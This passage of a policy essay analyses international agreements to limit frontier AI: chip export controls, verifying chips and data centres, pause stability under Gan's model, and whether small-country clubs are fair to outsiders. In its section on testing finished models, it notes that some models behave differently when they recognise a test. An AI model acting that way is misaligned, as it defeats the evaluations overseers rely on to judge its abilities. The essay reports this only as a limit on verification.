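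The United States has used this position mainly to favor its allies and slow its rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted every country into three groups. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the top group as a few close allies that faced almost no restrictions. A country's group depended mostly on its relations with Washington and much less on how it regulated AI. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, though the government might have traded that access for safety rules instead.

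Chip controls also have gaps. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that reports of smuggling and legal loopholes suggested vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. China is also trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, O'Keefe writes, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless China could join.

Withholding chips to stay ahead of China conflicts with offering them to win its cooperation. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told another Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pursue safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic would gain commercially if the controls held back Chinese competitors. If the controls stay in place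 whatever China does, Washington can't offer chips in return for accepting safety rules. It would have to offer something else, such as equal limits on American companies.

### What can inspectors check?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and divided verification into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure nobody misuses supervised chips. They think finding existing chips will be the first of these to become impossible.

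Large data centers are hard to hide. Satellites can reliably find those that use more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and the cooling equipment distinguishes them from warehouses. Smaller sites may escape notice. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year. The model would need 10,000 chips in just over two years and about 3,700 in three, so satellites could miss the site even if they worked as well as they do now.

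Records help to find the rest. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing a chip's owner does not reveal its location, however, and Epoch's catalog of large data centers accounted for only 15 percent of the total. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better than researchers working from public sources, but even 100,000 missing chips would fill ten sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

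New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check that it arrived at a monitored site. If they couldn't track a factory's output, the agreement could require the factory to close. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible today. If no new chips could disappear, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began.

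*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favors tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run across many sites. A company has little reason to do this now, because a single large data center is simpler, but a government hiding a treaty violation would have one.

Checking what a chip is doing is much harder than checking that it exists. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data center has no power, but if it is running, they have to tell whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a banned model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are still in research and development, including on-chip meters that count calculations, ways to prove how a developer trained a model,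 and built-in off-switches. Until engineers finish these, inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips, which few governments would want to give a rival. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of AI development, although governments are more likely to accept a limit.

Tests of finished models have a different weakness, because they can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails to help a tester design a pathogen may still be able to do so. The tester may have asked badly or given it the wrong tools, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Testers also need access to the model, which a government with a secret project would not give them. Tests therefore suit an agreement in which developers mostly cooperate, such as a shared rule on what to check before release.

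Research is the hardest activity to monitor, since a better training method can start as an idea in someone's head. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher and colleagues list 28 possible ways to check that nobody is working on a banned subject. They suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. As AI takes over more of the research, inspectors will have fewer people to interview. But both human and AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas, so monitoring chips would also help monitor research.

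Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An inspector can find and delete one copy, but others will remain.

### An agreement without the United States or China

The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and others could agree to admit only models that had passed a common set of tests. Together they have a larger market than the EU alone, so fewer companies could afford to ignore them. They could also warn one another about incidents and help hospitals protect their networks. These measures would reduce the harm AI does within their borders, much as the EU's AI Act is meant to, but they wouldn't stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model.

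In theory, such a group could do far more. If it included the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, its members could refuse to supply either superpower until both accepted limits. Neither superpower could quickly replace ASML's machines or TSMC's factories.

In practice, these countries have much to lose. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate by withholding them. The coalition would need nearly all the main suppliers to take part, and any one of them could profit by continuing to sell. A boycott would also leave the superpowers with the millions of chips they already have. This group could therefore bargain for a role in negotiations or for better access to models, but it probably could not force a halt.

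### An agreement with one of them

A group led by the United States would include the companies with the most capable models and most of the computing power. It could hold them all to the same rules, so that none lost business to another by being careful. This might prevent accidents like the two breaches in the summer of 2026. The group could also require companies to guard their model weights against theft.

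A partial agreement would do less to stop criminals, because they could switch to open-weight models from outside the group. The best of these are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average, and they are still only months behind. If an American company held back a model because it was too good at attacking hospitals, criminals could download a similar one a few months later. The delay would help only if hospitals used that time to fix their software.

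A group led by China would have the opposite strengths. China could require its companies to remove dangerous abilities from their models before publishing the weights, which would protect hospitals everywhere from some attacks. But the most capable models and most of the computing power would remain outside the agreement.

As the other superpower advanced, members of either group would see customers and specialists move abroad and would question why they were still holding back. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement twice, so its partners might hesitate to build an institution that depended on it.

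### An agreement with both

An agreement that included both superpowers could reduce the danger that, in racing each other, each cuts corners on safety because it expects the other to. It could also limit training itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Those are rough guesses, but the extra time would let the two governments recruit other countries and cut off chips to any that refused.

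The two countries would still need others to join eventually, since a single outsider could cause a catastrophe. A secret project by either country or a sudden advance in method could also undo the agreement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed for training by a factor of about seven, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. That was roughly two years of normal progress in one step. Another such advance could make a limit on training far too generous before negotiators could change it.

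Neither government has offered to accept limits like these. The dialogue they agreed on in September 2026 is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the talks to draft guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Both countries also belong to the Group of Twenty. Britain, which chairs the group next year, wants to use it to seek a single set of global safety standards, Borenstein and Peltz report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). The United States would probably object, as it did in the Security Council.

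### Would limits hand the lead to outsiders?

Sceptics of partial agreements think that careful countries would slow down and reckless ones would not. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules. If democracies fell behind, the world might end up with equally dangerous AI under a government that cared less about safety or freedom.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that China would negotiate in good faith. He writes that in talks on conventional weapons, China always proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own, and he thinks it might use AI talks to slow the United States. He adds that the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a shared fear of nuclear war, whereas China seems to believe it can manage the risks of AI without a pause. He thinks more members would make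 a deal even harder to reach, but that a deal without China would have limited value.

The economist Li Gan has quantified the danger of one country slowing down alone. In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind are both approaching AI that outperforms every human scientist. Capping the leader's risk each month makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe, but raises the chance that one of the two countries will. This is because the cap slows the leader late in the race, when the follower has highly capable AI and can catch up.

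The same model offers sceptics less support on how quickly a lead disappears. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the follower gets about 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. A short pause would therefore shrink the leader's lead but not immediately end it.

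If both countries stop development, neither loses ground to the other, and both face less risk and spend less. They can use some of that gain to pay for monitoring. Each is still tempted to restart in secret, so the monitoring must detect cheating early enough for the other to respond. Gan finds that a voluntary agreement can last if this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Lewis's worry about one-sided limits therefore supports rules that bind both countries equally, though China might refuse them.

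The time available to respond shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a cheat would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After two years of pause, with computing power doubling every six months, it would need less than half that time. The other country would have to watch more closely and pay more to do so, until the agreement was no longer worth the cost:

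| Conditions in Gan's example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. They rest on assumptions such as a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring and omits the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which was a large part of Stalin's objection to the Baruch Plan.

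If the model is roughly right, a long pause needs more than a promise to stop training. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. The agreement in Gan's example lasts little more than half as long, even when monitoring costs half as much. Because growth in chips shortens the time to respond, the two countries could also cap chip production, as two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would do. A cap would be expensive for chipmakers and for every country that wanted more of the AI that remained legal.

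## Are agreements among a few countries fair to the rest?

If the United States and China capped the production of AI chips, a hospital in Nairobi would pay more for computing because of a rule Kenya had no part in writing. The two countries could also set their limits just above their own best models, which would barely restrict them but would stop anyone else from catching up. Their companies hold most of the evidence about how dangerous the technology is, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a rule served safety or commercial interests. A country that needed their chips would also find it hard to refuse.

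Some of this unfairness would exist without any agreement, since Kenya is already affected by whatever American and Chinese companies release. How much an agreement adds depends on whom it restrains. If the two countries limit only their own companies, outsiders wait longer for better models but also get some protection. If they also refuse to sell chips to everyone else, they deny outsiders something they could otherwise have bought, which needs a much better justification. Few plans can avoid restricting outsiders entirely, because a single outsider could undo the agreement.

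### Negotiating behind closed doors

Rich countries ran much of the post-war economy the way critics now fear they will run AI. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye called this the "club model" in a 2001 essay, reprinted in Keohane's *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (2002). They meant a style of negotiating, which large institutions can also adopt, not a group that penalizes outsiders. From 1944 on, ministers from a fairly small number of rich countries negotiated in secret with their counterparts in the same field, then presented the result to their parliaments. Trade ministers ran GATT, and finance ministers ran the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

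Officials responsible for labor or the environment had no regular place in the trade talks. Voters saw only the finished package, so they couldn't tell how hard their government had fought for any part of it. Keohane and Nye thought this secrecy helped the system work. After the US Congress undid parts of a 1967 trade deal, other countries would not start another round until the United States changed its procedures, and Congress agreed to limit its power to undo such deals.

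The closed system became harder to defend as more countries joined and trade affected more people. India's commerce minister, Murasoli Maran, complained that only about 30 countries took part in consultations at the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle. More than 100 did not, and some delegates could not even enter the premises. According to Keohane and Nye, developing countries wanted to join the club and have more power in it, but opposed letting in campaign groups. Many of the protesters outside wanted the WTO to answer to the public.

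Critics call this lack of public control a democratic deficit. Keohane and Nye thought the charge was partly unfair to the WTO, which had a small staff, decided by consensus and answered to governments that were mostly elected. They thought its most serious weakness was having too few politicians accountable to voters for how they weighed trade against other goals, such as clean air. Agreements to limit AI could have the same weakness if security officials negotiated them and no negotiator had to answer to patients or schools.

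Giving each country one vote would not make such a body democratic, because a citizen of the Maldives would have more than 1,000 times the voting power of a citizen of China. If each person had one vote instead, everyone else would have to accept that Chinese and Indian voters could often outvote them. Keohane and Nye saw no sense of world community strong enough for people to accept this.

### A standard for legitimacy

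If world democracy is out of reach, outsiders need another way to judge an institution. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and Keohane propose judging it by its legitimacy, which they define as the right to rule. An institution can have that right without being fully just. They argue that people disagree too much about justice to make it the test, and that progress toward justice itself needs working institutions.

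Buchanan and Keohane also argue that an institution can be legitimate without every state's consent. Requiring unanimity would give tyrannies a veto, and a weak country's consent may mean little if staying out would ruin its trade. They look for the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, then ask whether the institution avoids serious injustice, provides benefits that no feasible alternative could, and does what it claims to do. Outsiders must also be able to get information about the institution and challenge its goals and whom it answers to.

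The Financial Action Task Force is a good test case for exclusive groups because it has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards against money laundering. The UN Security Council acts for a nearly universal organization, although only 15 countries sit on it at a time.

| Question | Financial Action Task Force | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|
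| Do democracies consent? | Most large ones are members; many smaller ones follow its rules without a vote | Yes, by belonging to the UN, but some object to the veto |
| Does it avoid serious injustice? | Mostly, though some governments have used its rules to harass charities | Its blacklists have frozen people's assets without a hearing |
| Does it provide benefits that alternatives could not? | It provides common rules, but their effect on crime is unclear | Yes, it can impose duties on every UN member |
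| Does it do what it claims? | It has been harder on poor countries than on some rich ones | A veto can stop it from acting against mass killing |
| Can outsiders challenge it? | Partly; it has changed its rules after complaints | Partly; people on one blacklist can appeal to an ombudsperson |

The task force mainly puts pressure on countries with weak controls by placing them on a "grey list", which makes foreign banks wary of them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF study that a listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Pakistan, which is not a member, was on the list from 2018 to 2022. The United States has never been on it, even though the task force gave it the lowest possible rating in 2016 for its rules for identifying who owns shell companies. Other members have been listed, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. In 2024 the task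 force changed its criteria to put less pressure on the poorest countries.

The Security Council has also responded to outside pressure. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measures freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism blacklist, because he had no chance to answer the evidence. The council created the ombudsperson the following year.

Buchanan and Keohane weigh most of their criteria together, so neither body clearly passes or fails. But the comparison does show that even when every country can join an organization, its most powerful part may not treat them equally. A partial agreement on AI would probably have the most trouble with openness. Its members could not publish exactly how a model helps someone design a pathogen, but outsiders would need a way to check that the danger was real. Members could let scientists from other countries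 examine the evidence in confidence.

### The nuclear haves and have-nots

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known agreement that allows some countries to keep a dangerous technology and forbids it to others. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid." He objected that a country's rights depended on whether it had tested a bomb by a certain date, and that the five recognized nuclear powers showed little sign of giving up their weapons.

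The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because of American and Russian cuts. But all five powers are modernizing their weapons, and China is building more. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that a country without the bomb often has more to fear from a neighbor's bomb than from America's. Argentina and Brazil refused for decades to join the treaty, which they saw as discriminatory, but each worried about the other's nuclear work. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, and both joined the treaty later that decade. The push for the treaty also came partly from outside the great powers. Ireland began campaigning for an agreement of this kind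 at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously backed its proposal in 1961.

This is a good reason for a country without nuclear weapons to prefer the treaty to no treaty, but it doesn't make the division fair. By Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, the treaty does well on benefits but badly on doing what it claims, because the five powers promised to pursue disarmament but still have nuclear weapons. A similar division in AI could be harder to accept because the same advanced model might help with both medical research and biological weapons, whereas countries can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons.

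### What other governments want

At the UN in September 2026, governments outside the main AI powers disagreed about how much to regulate the technology, but many objected to others deciding for them. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). He argued that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would widen and a safety policy could become a means of exclusion (Geo News, 2026, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*). He wanted the decisions to be made in UN forums open to every country, although Pakistan is also a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

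Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should be able to shape the rules because the technology would affect them all. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey said a common legal framework was long overdue and urged faster work on a UN convention on AI. He also wanted to abolish the Security Council veto, according to Euronews' *Turkey's president urges UN to abolish Security Council veto power* (2026). If the veto remained and a universal convention relied on the council for enforcement, the United States and China could still veto enforcement against themselves.

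Other governments were more concerned about access. Bangladesh asked for technology, training and affordable prices. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a fund to help countries build their own capacity. It and South Africa also linked AI to their minerals, which give them bargaining power. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating in advance.

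Jahangir and Hendrix collected only a selection of speeches, and a speech at the UN commits a government to very little. Still, the disagreement matters to anyone who hopes that including every country would produce strict rules, because universal talks would have to satisfy Nigeria and Argentina as well as Barbados. Governments also don't always treat universal and partial agreements as alternatives. Turkey and South Africa both backed the Finnish-Norwegian call for tighter control of frontier models that same week.

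### Choosing between rival forums

Countries excluded from one group can look for another, but Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, worries that those without much capacity of their own will end up choosing between other people's blocs instead of shaping the rules. Schoemaker points out that within a few weeks in July, the UN and China offered competing approaches to governing AI, alongside the American-led Pax Silica. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also proposed an American standards body, funded by AI companies, that would vet frontier models before they entered the US market.

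Powerful countries can move an issue to whichever forum suits them. In the 1980s the United States and its allies wanted stronger patent rules, which developing countries were resisting at the World Intellectual Property Organization. They took the subject to the GATT talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. The resulting 1994 agreement required WTO members to protect patents on medicines, though poorer countries got extra time. The legal scholars Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that splitting international rules among many institutions favors strong states, because they have the means to create or abandon institutions, while weaker states struggle to keep a coalition together across them.

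Weaker countries can change forums too. *Regime Shifting* (2004), by Laurence Helfer, another legal scholar, describes how developing countries and campaigners took their complaints about patents to health, farming and human rights bodies. In 2001 WTO members declared that the patent agreement should not stop governments from protecting public health. That success came after years of effort and a public outcry over the price of AIDS drugs.

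Overlapping institutions also give countries a fallback when one institution fails. After the WTO's appeals body stopped working, the EU, China, Canada and others set up a substitute in 2020 that any WTO member can join. Most WTO members, including the United States, have not joined, and the substitute has decided very few cases, but the countries that joined still have somewhere to appeal. Much international rule-making already happens outside the UN. The American Interest's *The Paradox of International Action* (2006) notes that other institutions set rules for bank settlements, communications protocols and internet domain names.

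Overlapping regulation makes AI safer only if developers can't choose their regulator. Suppose two bodies test models, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of approving a dangerous one. If the developer needs approval from both, the model has a 4 percent chance of getting through. If either approval is enough, the chance is 36 percent, higher than with one body. Countries can therefore let rival testing bodies exist without accepting every body's approval, much as European ports inspect ships whatever flag they fly.

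A small group of countries can also help negotiations among all countries. Falkner (2015) thought climate clubs could give the great powers a better setting for bargaining and help restore confidence in the wider negotiations, though they were unlikely to remove the main obstacles to an ambitious global deal.

### Can founders make a small agreement fairer?

The simplest remedy is to let in any country that accepts the rules. The ozone agreement did this and eventually included every country, though its trade restrictions and payments also helped. Membership is less open when existing members choose whom to admit. India has been trying since 2016 to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, and China has blocked it. China spent 15 years negotiating its own entry into the trade system. If Pax Silica admits countries according to their political alignment, as Schoemaker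 says, then promising to use AI safely will not be enough to get in.

There is better evidence for sharing money and technology. China and India joined the ozone agreement only after rich countries created the Multilateral Fund. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to buy. Under a 2011 agreement, companies that use the WHO's sample-sharing network help pay for it and promise a share of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic. The companies have made payments, but their promise to share products is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since the agreement.

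Sharing a dangerous technology can backfire. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving help with civilian nuclear power were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced military threats. For AI, members could reduce this risk by keeping the model weights and letting outsiders use the models on monitored computers. Outsiders would then depend on members not to cut them off, so the arrangement would need some guarantee of continued access.

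Founders could also give votes to the countries their rules affect. Recipients of aid have half the votes on the board of the Global Fund, which pays for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and major decisions need a two-thirds majority among both donors and recipients. The fund has helped save millions of lives, though probably more because of its money than its voting rules. Cabrera (2007) would go further at the WTO, matching people's influence to the reach of its rules and eventually creating a parliamentary assembly. Keohane and Nye thought a WTO parliament was an illusion, and no global institution has a parliament with real lawmaking power.

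The 12 founders of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let other countries join, but a newcomer can vote only after doing substantial research in Antarctica. In 1983 Malaysia complained at the UN that a small, privileged group was running the continent. India and Brazil gained votes that year and China did in 1985, and 29 countries now have them. The founders kept the treaty going by giving votes to countries that might have led the opposition. The rule still favors countries that can afford polar research, and Malaysia, which joined in 2011, has no vote. If votes on AI depended on having a frontier laboratory, countries such as Pakistan would go without one for a very long time.

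A timetable for sharing power has the weakest record, because those who hold power can delay. In 2010, IMF members agreed to shift about 6 percent of quota shares, which determine voting power, to emerging and developing economies. They aimed to finish by late 2012, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015.

An expiry date gives outsiders more leverage, since the founders need their consent to renew the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to extend it indefinitely as part of a package of promises. One was to finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, which governments did. Another was to work toward a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. That goal has still not been met, and the countries that most wanted it can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.
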